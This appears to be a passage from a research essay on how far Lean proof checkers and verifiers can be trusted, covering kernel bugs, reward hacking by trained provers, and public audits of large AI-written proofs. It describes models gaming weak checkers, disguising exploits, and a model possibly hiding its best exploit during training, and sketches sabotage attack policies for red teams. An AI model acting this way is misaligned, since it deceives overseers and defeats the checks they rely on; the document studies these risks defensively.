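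The table compares how these faults affected the three kernels, using the postmortem and Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026.

| Component that failed | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types (the Collatz case) | Accepted the false proof | Old version accepted it through a separate bug in projections | Had the same bug |
| Test for whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Accepted the same false proof | Developers believe it was safe |
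| Memory of earlier comparisons | Accepted the false proofs | Rejected both | Not reported |
| Reference counter in Lean's runtime | Vulnerable | Safe | Not reported, but it uses the same runtime |
| Large-number library, GMP | Vulnerable in rare cases | Safe if it does not use GMP | Not reported |

The official kernel was vulnerable in every row. An up-to-date nanoda is known to have failed only in the proposition test, where the developers believe lean4lean was safe, so running current versions of all three would have helped. But in each of the first two rows, two kernels accepted the same false proof within a month.

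A sandbox and a second kernel also help only if people wait for their results before accepting a proof. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a low-level function that extracts substrings. The company found the fault, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method. The fault was not in the kernel's logic, so a separate kernel would presumably have rejected the proof, but someone who trusted the editor's blue check marks would not have run one.

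### Are the kernels' failures independent?

In a June talk, Lean (2026) listed four kernels, two of them in Rust, and argued that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that a single kernel would miss. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a Hindustan Times article about an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, makes the stronger claim that a bug in one version "is unlikely to be present in another".

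Suppose that each of two kernels misses an attack with probability 1%. If the failures are independent, both miss it with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. In general, the probability is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second factor is 1% only if the two kernels miss attacks independently. It can be much higher even if the two programmers never spoke, because some parts of a kernel are difficult for everybody. Suppose 2% of attacks target such a part, each kernel independently misses half of these, and neither misses any other attack. Each kernel then misses 1% of all attacks, and both miss 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if all misses were independent.

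John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. The programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

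Extra versions are still useful. If two kernels also failed together ten times as often as independence predicts, both would miss 0.1% of attacks in the example, far fewer than the 1% that one kernel would miss alone. The factor of ten does not carry over to proof checkers, which are a different kind of program, but the experiment does show that separate authorship alone cannot justify multiplying the rates.

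Lean's kernels are less independent than Knight and Leveson's programs. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. The shared bug in the test for propositions may have a similar origin, or two people may have made the same mistake. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests kernels, includes one that is openly a modified copy of nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* reports that this kernel rejected all 49 bad proofs in the site's test suite. Running the modified copy beside nanoda still adds little protection against a bug in the code they share.

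It also accepted only 100 of 102 valid proofs. If users require every kernel to accept a proof, each added kernel can reject a valid one, and investigating these false alarms uses part of the audit budget. The developers describe this kernel as experimental, so its figures are not typical.

The larger objection to multiplying the rates is that an attacker chooses which proofs to submit. Knight and Leveson used random inputs, which measure how often two programs fail together by accident. An attacker needs only one invalid proof that both kernels accept, however rare such proofs are, and can search for it. The kernels are public, so the attacker can run them on its own machine as often as it likes and submit nothing until every kernel accepts. Even at the optimistic rate of 0.01% per attempt, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. At 0.5%, 460 attempts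 have a 90% chance.

The attacker also doesn't need the kernels to share a bug. The Collatz proof combined two unrelated bugs in one file. Lean's developers explain that the official kernel's bug made this easier, because the part that kernel failed to inspect could hold material aimed at another checker. Not every pair of bugs can be combined so easily, but finding no shared bug in the two kernels' code would not have ruled out this attack.

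A red-team evaluation should therefore attack the whole set of kernels at once and count a success only when one proof passes them all. Testing each kernel separately and multiplying the success rates would greatly underestimate the chance of such a success. The red team should also know which versions the defenders run, since a week's delay in updating nanoda decided the outcome in the Collatz case.

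Defenders might keep one kernel private so that an attacker cannot practise against it, but fewer people would then look for its bugs. They can also save every accepted proof and check it again whenever somebody fixes a kernel. The fixed version of nanoda rejects a proof that the previous version accepted a week earlier, so rechecking can expose an attack that has already succeeded. Rechecking takes only computing time, but it may come too late if the software is already in use.

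Suspicious proofs leave other traces. A Lean programmer who contributed to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* tried writing the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean source. Lean rejected it with an error before it reached the kernel. Even displaying the definition in the editor caused a fault. He argues that a trick that gets past the kernel will seldom look normal under every other inspection, and has bet a colleague that experts will expose such a proof in under 48 hours. These inspections add protection beyond what another kernel provides, but an attacker who knows about them can test against them, and a small trick is much harder to find in millions of lines of proof.

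### Checkers with a proof of correctness

One could instead prove that the checker is correct. Mathematicians had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if a slightly strengthened form of standard set theory is, but that result doesn't cover errors in the programs that implement the logic. The Collatz bug was such an error, and a proof about the program would address bugs of that kind.

The lean4lean project is attempting this in Lean, but the treatment of inductive types is among the parts still missing from the proof. The Collatz bug was in that part, so the unfinished proof gave no protection against it. The work is hard partly because Lean has no complete mathematical description of what its kernel should accept. Someone has to write that specification first, and like any specification, it could be unfaithful. Using Lean to verify a checker for Lean is also somewhat circular, because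 a soundness bug in Lean could let through a false proof that the checker is sound.

Candle, the checker that Kumar's company uses and that he helped write, avoids this circularity. Its developers used another system, HOL4, to prove that Candle correctly implements the logic of HOL Light, down to the machine code. But Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, so it cannot directly replace Lean's kernel. Lean's users would have to translate their proofs, and the translation would also need checking.

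Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models is a more limited attempt. It translates Lean's complicated inductive types into simpler definitions, which a simpler checker could then verify. This is similar to what Paulson wants but does not require replacing Lean. The tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs that exploited the kernel's stored results of earlier comparisons. This was a very small test, since there were only two proofs and both relied on the same bug.

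Even a complete proof that lean4lean's source code is correct would not rule out bugs in the software it runs on. The overflowing reference counter, for example, was in the C++ runtime that compiled Lean programs depend on. Running nanoda alongside lean4lean would still be worthwhile, because nanoda does not use that runtime.

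## Models that exploited weak checks during training

Proof checkers also help train the models whose proofs they check. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (the score is called the *reward*), and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the program rewards answers that do not do the task, the model may learn to give them, even though nobody told it to attack anything. These cases show which flaws are easy to find by trial and error.

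A model can receive an undeserved reward because the checker gives a wrong verdict, such as reporting a proof that does not exist, or because the verdict is correct but the specification is weak. Evaluators should count these cases separately, since repairing the checker fixes only the first.

### The fault in Lean's `apply?`

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) introduced two models trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. According to a summary of the paper, *deepseek prover v2 overview*, the small model solved 13 problems that the large one missed in PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. The paper presented this as a newly discovered skill in using Lean's functions for cardinals (the sizes of sets).

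In early May 2025, Poiroux, Rute and Baksys (2025) discussed on the Lean community's chat server why some of the published proofs contained `apply?`. This command helps people write proofs by searching Lean's library for a result that might complete the current step. If it remains in the finished proof, it leaves a gap, as `sorry` does. Lean should have reported the gap.

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the missing messages to a fault in Lean 4.9.0, which he used to "prove" `False` in two lines. One line introduces a type at a universe level that the theorem does not declare, which is an error, and the other calls `apply?`. Lean apparently detects the error and does not store the theorem, but `apply?` suppresses the error message, along with its own warning about the gap in the proof. A program that checks only for messages will therefore accept the proof.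 In the same week, Rute (2025) pointed out that the cardinal functions raise the type level in the way that triggers the fault, and that this trick was common in the 7-billion-parameter model's proofs.

At least part of the new skill was therefore an exploit. *LeanTree* (2025) names two of the invalid PutnamBench proofs and suggests that the small model beat the large one on such problems because only the small one had learned the exploit. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* counts at least three affected proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F. Lean's developers have since fixed the fault, which affected versions before 4.20.0. The kernel had not accepted anything false. If Zhu is right, it never accepted the theorem at all, and checking whether the theorem existed in Lean would have exposed the problem.

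### What an audit removed

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the small DeepSeek model and two other provers under Lean 4.15.0, which still has the fault. Without training the models further, they compared two ways of using a fixed number of attempts. In whole-proof sampling, the model writes separate proofs of the same theorem. In tree search, it first proposes steps in words, then writes proofs that follow them, and the search concentrates on the steps whose proofs compile. Bodla and Yang had Lean list the axioms that each compiled proof depended on, and they rejected any proof that depended on the axiom that stands for a missing step.

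The table gives the DeepSeek model's results on the 659 problems of PutnamBench.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Removed by the audit | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 (31%) | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 (44%) | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 (41%) | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 (43%) | 25 |

Quadrupling the number of whole-proof sampling attempts produced five more apparent solutions but only one more that survived the audit. These are single runs, so a difference of one or two problems may be due to chance. Tree search found more good proofs as well as more bad ones, and Bodla and Yang do not blame it for the larger number of bad ones. The audit removed nothing from the other two provers' results or from the DeepSeek model's results on three other benchmarks, so the exploit was limited to one model on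 one kind of problem.

In Zhu's case, Lean never stored the theorem. In their printed example, Lean stored the theorem with the missing-step axiom attached, but the evaluation software missed the axiom because it searched the proof's text for the word `sorry`. A harness should therefore confirm that the theorem exists and list its axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* suggests that comparator would not have caught the `apply?` bug, but comparator's check should fail in Zhu's case because there is no theorem to export.

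### Weak contracts in Dafny

In the next experiment, the verifier worked correctly. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. A program earned the full reward if it verified and a small reward if it only compiled. Over 500 training steps and about 200,000 verifier calls, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

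The run had logged answers to five such tasks, which Tan then read. One, "Cowbell Packing", required only that the result be at least 0, so the model returned 0 for every input. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function in the same file that computes ab − a − b + 1, and the model simply called that function.

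Tan classes both programs as specification hacking, but a control evaluation should treat them differently. The cowbell program is wrong whenever the correct answer is positive, so any such input exposes the error. The farm program gives the correct answer as long as the helper is correct, so it would still be useful to someone who wants the area of a farm, but the task no longer tests whether the model can devise an algorithm. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often either kind of hack occurred.

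The training method can teach a model such habits even if it rarely finds an exploit at first. It compares eight answers to the same task and reinforces those that score above the others. Suppose the model can't do a task honestly but stumbles on an exploit in 1% of its answers. The chance that at least one of the eight contains the exploit is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. When that happens, training reinforces only the exploit, ignoring the partial credit for compiling. Over 13 passes through the tasks, roughly the length of Tan's run, the chance of this happening at least once is 65%, even if the exploit rate stays at 1%.

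Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept the best 1,149. A new run on these ended with a reward of 0.097 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.539 at the end of the first run. The difference cannot all be attributed to exploits, because the filter also removed easy tasks. A later run deducted points for changing the specification or writing `assume false`, which lets Dafny prove anything. Tan acknowledges that such rules catch obvious violations but cannot fully detect a specification that was weak from the start.

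A model that writes its own specification, unlike the model in Tan's tasks, can get the reward most easily by weakening the specification. *Re:Form* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded a model for Dafny specifications that compiled and matched given code. The model learned to write weak ones, and the researchers had to add a reward for logical strength. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false". Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification. The rule alone would not stop a weak postcondition such as "the result is at least 0". *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward completeness.

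### Shortcuts that fail when the names change

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, looked for shortcuts by renaming the objects in a problem after the model had answered it. Each task describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east, and asks for a rule that explains this. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut lists the answers: "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east". A verifier that checks only whether each train gets the right label accepts both. The rule still works after the trains and cars are renamed, because their colours stay the same, but the list fails because it relies on the old names.

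Each model received 1,000 tasks. GPT-5-nano took a shortcut on 368 of them and GPT-5 on 4. GPT-5-mini took a shortcut on 83 at its highest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and none at the lowest. Shortcuts were most common on the hardest tasks. On the 250 hardest, GPT-5-nano found a real rule for 3% and took a shortcut on 74%.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, because they found none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or the Ministral models. This comparison is weak because two OLMo models trained with such verifiers also took no shortcuts, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. A better comparison is between the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, which took no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer and took 13.

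The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the reward kept rising after step 250 but the score on renamed problems levelled off, and the gap between the two reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

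The second model may still have been prone to taking shortcuts, despite the near-zero gap. The researchers used renaming both to train the model and to measure the gap, so neither step would detect a shortcut that survives renaming, such as returning 0 for every cowbell problem.

### Testing a checker before training

Developers could look for such weaknesses before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote three small checkers with deliberate bugs and ran them on wrong answers. The arithmetic checker accepted 83% of them, the checker for software tool commands 87%, and the checker for Python programs 56%. Stricter versions accepted none of the same answers.

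Ray also repaired the checkers one step at a time, which separates the two kinds of error. At first the Python checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped treating printed text as a returned value, and none once it also ran hidden tests. So 29 of the errors came from a bug in the checker, and the other 26 from tests that were too weak.

A simple search that chose from a fixed pool of answer templates found an exploit for the arithmetic checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all of them. Ray planted the bugs and trained no language model, so the figures don't measure how common such bugs are in practice. They do suggest that a few hours of testing could prevent a lot of wasted training.

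In most such research, nobody knows the true score of each answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task that a program can score exactly. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, with 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out which features determined the decision. The exact score rewards the model for citing those features and no others. The researchers trained the model against seven kinds of degraded verifier while also computing the exact score.

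One degraded verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to cite almost every feature, for example eight where three mattered. On new policies it scored 0.940 on this verifier, but its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871.

Random errors could do as much harm, but they were easier to notice. A verifier that misread each feature 30% of the time left the model with an exact score of 0.641. That verifier's own score at the end of training was only 0.456, so developers would have known something was wrong. Several other faults, including an out-of-date copy of the policy in the verifier, were harmless because they rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher.

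Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted much of this by measuring how often each verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations, and whether it scored too high or too low on average. The direction of the effect was more consistent than its size. Training on the sufficiency check gave results 0.218 worse than training on the exact score in the original experiment, but only 0.017 to 0.096 worse in ten repetitions with other software, models and settings. The difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only seven of the ten.

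The table separates the two kinds of error in the studies that counted individual answers or described them.

| Source | Wrong verdicts | Correct verdicts on a weak specification or test |
|---|---|---|
| *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, on `apply?` | At least 3 proofs | Not part of this case |
| Bodla and Yang, DeepSeek model on PutnamBench | 4 to 19 proofs per run | Not examined |
| Tan | None reported | Found among 5 logged tasks, no rate |
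| Helff and colleagues | None reported | 0 to 368 of 1,000 tasks, depending on the model |
| Ray, Python checker with planted bugs | 29 of 100 wrong programs | 26 of 100 wrong programs |

The numbers are not comparable across rows, but the two columns call for different remedies. Bodla and Yang could find wrong verdicts by running one command on every proof. For Tan's cowbell problem, someone had to compare the specification with the task to see that requiring a non-negative answer was not enough.

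### How close this is to sabotage

These cases show that models can find holes in a checker and that training can push them to do so, but not that a model wanted to harm anyone or hide what it had done. The DeepSeek model left `apply?` visible in its solutions, and Rute first suggested searching them for the word. Training gave the model no reason to hide it, since the evaluation software did not check for it.

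Helff and colleagues see a hint of concealment in one of GPT-5's answers. The answer was phrased as a rule, but the rule was that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on through the list. They suggest that training may encourage models to disguise exploits as well as find them. That is possible, but the plain list passed the same verifier, and the task asked for a rule, so a model that can't find one may just put its list into the required form.

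Sabotage would also look different from reward exploitation. A model that exploits a reward does so wherever honest work is hard, and it repeats whatever succeeded. Tan found that the logged answers became short and settled into repeated templates, which makes this behaviour fairly easy to spot. A saboteur might do honest work on 999 modules and plant one flaw in the module that handles secret keys. It would also need a program that works on ordinary inputs, since a cowbell program that always returns 0 would fail the first time anyone used it.

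Helff and colleagues cite 2025 research that links reward hacking in training to misalignment more generally. If this also happens in provers, a weak checker could help create the hostile model that a control evaluation only assumes. None of the five 2026 training and verifier studies tests for this. The closest result shows a bad habit carrying over to new tasks, which is still far from an intent to cause harm. Arunkumar and colleagues moved their model to real access policies it had never seen, and it kept citing nearly every feature. This habit earned it the highest overall score of any version they tested on those policies, so the average hid the problem.

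### Can developers patch the exploits as they appear?

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* predicts that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Rute gives a simple example of a loophole that Lean's standard tools miss. A file can redefine the plus sign on natural numbers to mean multiplication and then prove "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 1 × 0 is 0, but Lean displays the theorem with an ordinary plus sign. Rute warns that a model could easily discover such a trick and use it repeatedly.

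Adding a check for each known trick reduces exploits, but the reward then favours tricks that the new check misses. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks, with 10 honest successes and 40 exploits. A new check that catches 90% of the exploits leaves 4, so exploits fall from 80% of the rewarded answers to 29%. The developers cannot see the remaining 4, and further training can make them more common.

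Hardening has nevertheless worked against specific faults. Lean's developers fixed `apply?`, and *LeanTree* bans the command by default. Developers can also test every later version of a checker against known exploits. The model that Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the exact score also improved on the real task, so optimisation is not harmful in itself, and more of it is welcome when the check is correct.

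As with the kernels, patches help only when people install them. Bodla and Yang used a vulnerable version of Lean more than a year after Zhu's diagnosis, though they knew about the fault and audited their results. New faults also keep appearing. Trail of Bits reported one in September 2026 that a release candidate of the next version already fixed.

Hardening the checks is a convincing answer for proofs, which independent software can recheck, but much less so for specifications, because no list covers every clause a specification might lack and each task needs its own. Screening tasks before training would help. Tan did this with a model's ratings, and SpecGuard does it by looking for tests that contradict the task. Developers should also keep at least one check out of the reward and use it only for measurement, perhaps with canary statements among the training problems. If a model's reward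 rises but its score on the separate check does not, the model has probably found an exploit.

None of the five 2026 studies adds a check, trains a model against it, and then uses a different test to look for exploits the check misses. That experiment is the main thing missing from this debate, and it would show how quickly models shift to exploits that developers are not checking for.

### Turning exploits into attack policies

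Exploits from training give a red team attacks that a model has already found without help. Most need some changes before they resemble sabotage:

- The farm task suggests putting the fault in the helper. An attacker who writes both files could make `RemainingFarmArea` return 0 for one particular width. The program and the specification both use the helper, so they agree on every input and Dafny accepts the program.
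- The lists disguised as rules suggest a program that recognises the reviewers' usual test inputs and behaves properly only on those.
- The padded explanations suggest burying a weak specification under many true but irrelevant clauses, to use up the reviewers' time and impress a model that rewards thoroughness.
- The `apply?` proofs suggest looking for any state in which Lean fails without printing a message.

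A model that learned to exploit a weak checker could also serve as the red team. Philipp's AI agents refused to attack when he told them to, but the DeepSeek model submits invalid proofs without being told to. To get a red team that at least adapts to the defences, evaluators could train a model to pass all of the defenders' checks on tasks with hidden reference specifications. They could then count the answers that pass the checks but don't meet the reference specification.

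It would still imitate a saboteur poorly in some respects. The reward does not encourage it to prefer valuable targets, to wait, or to keep the program working on ordinary inputs, so evaluators would have to reward those things too. Like the known faults in benchmarks, the published exploits are only those that somebody noticed. A model that meant to cause harm might avoid its best exploit throughout training, because using it could lead the developers to find it and fix the checker.

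## Large AI-written proofs checked in public

Most of the invalid proofs that models found in training were short enough to read. In the autumn of 2026, AI models helped produce formal proofs of famous theorems. Nobody can read these proofs in full, and mathematicians had to decide in public whether to believe them. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted a flaw in the proofs, so this work can't be used to estimate a detection rate. The public checking is still the best available evidence of how experts audit a formal proof too large to read, and of how much they depend on a statement they already trust.

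### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the conjecture with the help of the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper.

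HeadTopics' Japanese report *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts the library at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it. Alpöge cannot vouch for all of it either. He began the work in earnest on 6 October, and says that Claude was far ahead of him in the final stages and that the proof uses methods outside his field that he does not fully understand.

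### The four criteria

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They applied four criteria from a blog post of 12 November by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. The post appeared eight days before the proof, so the communities did not invent a standard to fit the result. The criteria are:

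1. The formal statement of the theorem is correct.
2. The library compiles.
3. The library proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

For the first criterion, Mathlib already contained a formal statement, so nobody had to judge one written by Claude. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In English, the statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. A mathematician can check the statement in a minute but must also trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll used their theory of zeta and related functions to prove a classic theorem about primes, and a serious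 mistake in the definitions would probably have blocked that proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who published a log of his checks, also tested whether he could use the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a good test of a formal statement, because a statement that was too weak would not imply them. But it does not show whether the proof is valid, because the same results would also follow from a theorem proved by a trick.

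On the second criterion, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof file, so a corrupted download or faulty computer is unlikely to explain the result. Their matching files are weaker evidence against an attacker, because a hostile program inside the library could produce the same file on every machine. The volunteers also put their computers at risk, since compiling the library runs any programs inside it.

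The third criterion needed a trusted file. Community members wrote one that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that the statement matched the theorem in Alpöge's library. If Claude had quietly redefined the zeta function for use in the theorem, this comparison should have failed.

Finally, several checkers examined the exported proof, where code hidden in the source files could not interfere. According to HeadTopics' account of Sutherland's log, con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds and nanoda in 27 minutes 42 seconds. lean4lean accepted every file, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computation steps. The proof depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

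According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, con-leche and con-ron have both been formally proved sound, assuming set theory. This is a considerable advance, since lean4lean's correctness proof was still incomplete when the Collatz bug was discovered, and it makes a similar bug much less likely to get past every checker. The guarantee still depends on the compiler and the hardware. con-leche was also used for both the comparison and the proof check, so a fault in it could have affected both, though other tools also did each job.

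Some complete rechecks were still running on 22 November, according to menow.fr. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had repeated the checks without finding an error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

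The library also proves a "generalised" Riemann Hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions. Some mathematicians use that name for a claim about many more functions. The difference is harmless here because it is clear from Sutherland's log, but no proof checker tests whether a theorem matches the name people give it.

If the library contained a trick that every checker missed, reviewers would be unlikely to find it by reading a sample. With the trick in a single file, reviewers who read 100 files at random would have a 0.06% chance of opening that file.

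### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines of Lean. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them.

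According to Anthropic's account of the run, people wrote only the one-line goal in Lean. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. This would be a poor way to approve a software specification, but it does no harm to the proof of Fermat's theorem. If an intermediate statement is weaker than its author intended, either the rest of the proof doesn't need the missing part or Lean rejects the proof. Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem needs to read its statement, because it may prove less than its name suggests.

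Buzzard has led a human effort to formalise the same theorem since 2024. He compiled Anthropic's code himself, ran comparator, and then looked for cheating by asking an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines. Buzzard inspected them and found that they defined a convenience command for writing proofs.

This is a very simple suspicion score, and it reduced 13.4 million lines to about 100. It would probably have exposed the false Collatz proof, which needed a program that runs while Lean builds the file. But it would miss an exploit made only of ordinary definitions and proofs, or one the agent left off its list. A conventional program could probably do most of the filtering and would be harder to deceive.

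Buzzard thinks it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the Fermat proof. He also puts the odds that Wiles's original proof is correct at 99.9%, so even if the Lean proof were bogus, the theorem would almost certainly still be true, and nobody could expose the error by finding a counterexample. The Riemann Hypothesis had no earlier proof, so mathematicians' confidence in that result depends much more on the checkers.

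### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. Most came without a Lean proof. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results by then, which is consistent with the 42% given in Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

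OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing proofs and clarifying hypotheses. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

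No published account appears to identify any of the 17 manuscripts as having a Lean proof. Lean would reject an argument that fails because of a wrong sign, so the three withdrawn manuscripts probably had no Lean proof of the part that failed. They might still have had a Lean proof of something else, such as a weaker theorem.

Researchers have found faults in AI-made formalisations, including some related to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to 24tv.ua's summary of an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee. The summary does not specify whether the faults were in the proofs, which would suggest a fault in Lean's checker, or in the statements, which is much more likely.

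Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but the true error rate could be far higher because few people have read the rest. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries about the majority that Lean has not checked. Lee used GPT-5.6 Sol to audit one prominent result, and it labelled the manuscript a serious hallucination. That label is hard to use without knowing how often the model also applies it to sound work.

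OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones the model failed to solve. Auditors need those too, because if a check wrongly passed only one failed attempt in 1,000, roughly 3,600 failures would add three or four bogus results to the collection.

A stricter publication rule would also help. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on Navier–Stokes, announced three results with Lean proofs and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

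### From one sentence to a long specification

The Lean community had discussed how to judge such proofs almost a year earlier. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) called for trusted files stating famous open problems, so that anyone could compare a claimed proof with them. At the time, Rute did not know whether anyone used comparator. Elliot Glazer imagined a website that would accept a proof of Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` and congratulate the author. He thought people had already scrutinised that definition thoroughly.

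In the same discussion, Timothy Chow considered famous conjectures the easier case. He thinks it is considerably harder to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an obscure lemma in a preprint, even if the author is honest and helpful.

A project of November 2026 is closer to Chow's hard case. The start-up Axiom announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a huge online reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, puts the result at about 16 million lines. That is about as much code as in the Riemann proof, but there is far more for a trusted person to read:

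| Work | Lean code | What a trusted reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million lines | One line about whole numbers |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17.4 million lines | One sentence and Mathlib's definition of the zeta function |
| Stacks Project | About 16 million lines | The definitions and theorems from 7,654 pages |

Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, wants the definitions "to not fight with each other". Lean can help, since contradictory theorems would reveal a false axiom or a soundness bug. But a wrong definition can be consistent with everything around it, and every theorem that uses it will then be about something other than what was intended.

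The chance of an error also grows with the number of statements. Suppose that 1% of formal statements are still unfaithful after a careful expert has read them. A result that depends on one statement then has a 1% chance of relying on an unfaithful one. In a collection of 300 statements, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 95% if the errors are independent.

A specification for software or a physical system can be longer still, and often nobody has written one before. The specification for a hospital drug pump, for example, has to cover the permitted flow rates, the alarms, the failure of each sensor, and what the pump does when power returns after an outage. It also needs a mathematical model of the motor and tubing. If an untrusted model writes all of this, engineers can still run every checker, but comparator has no trusted statement to compare it with. If the specification omits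 restarts, a pump that doubles the dose after a power cut may pass every check.

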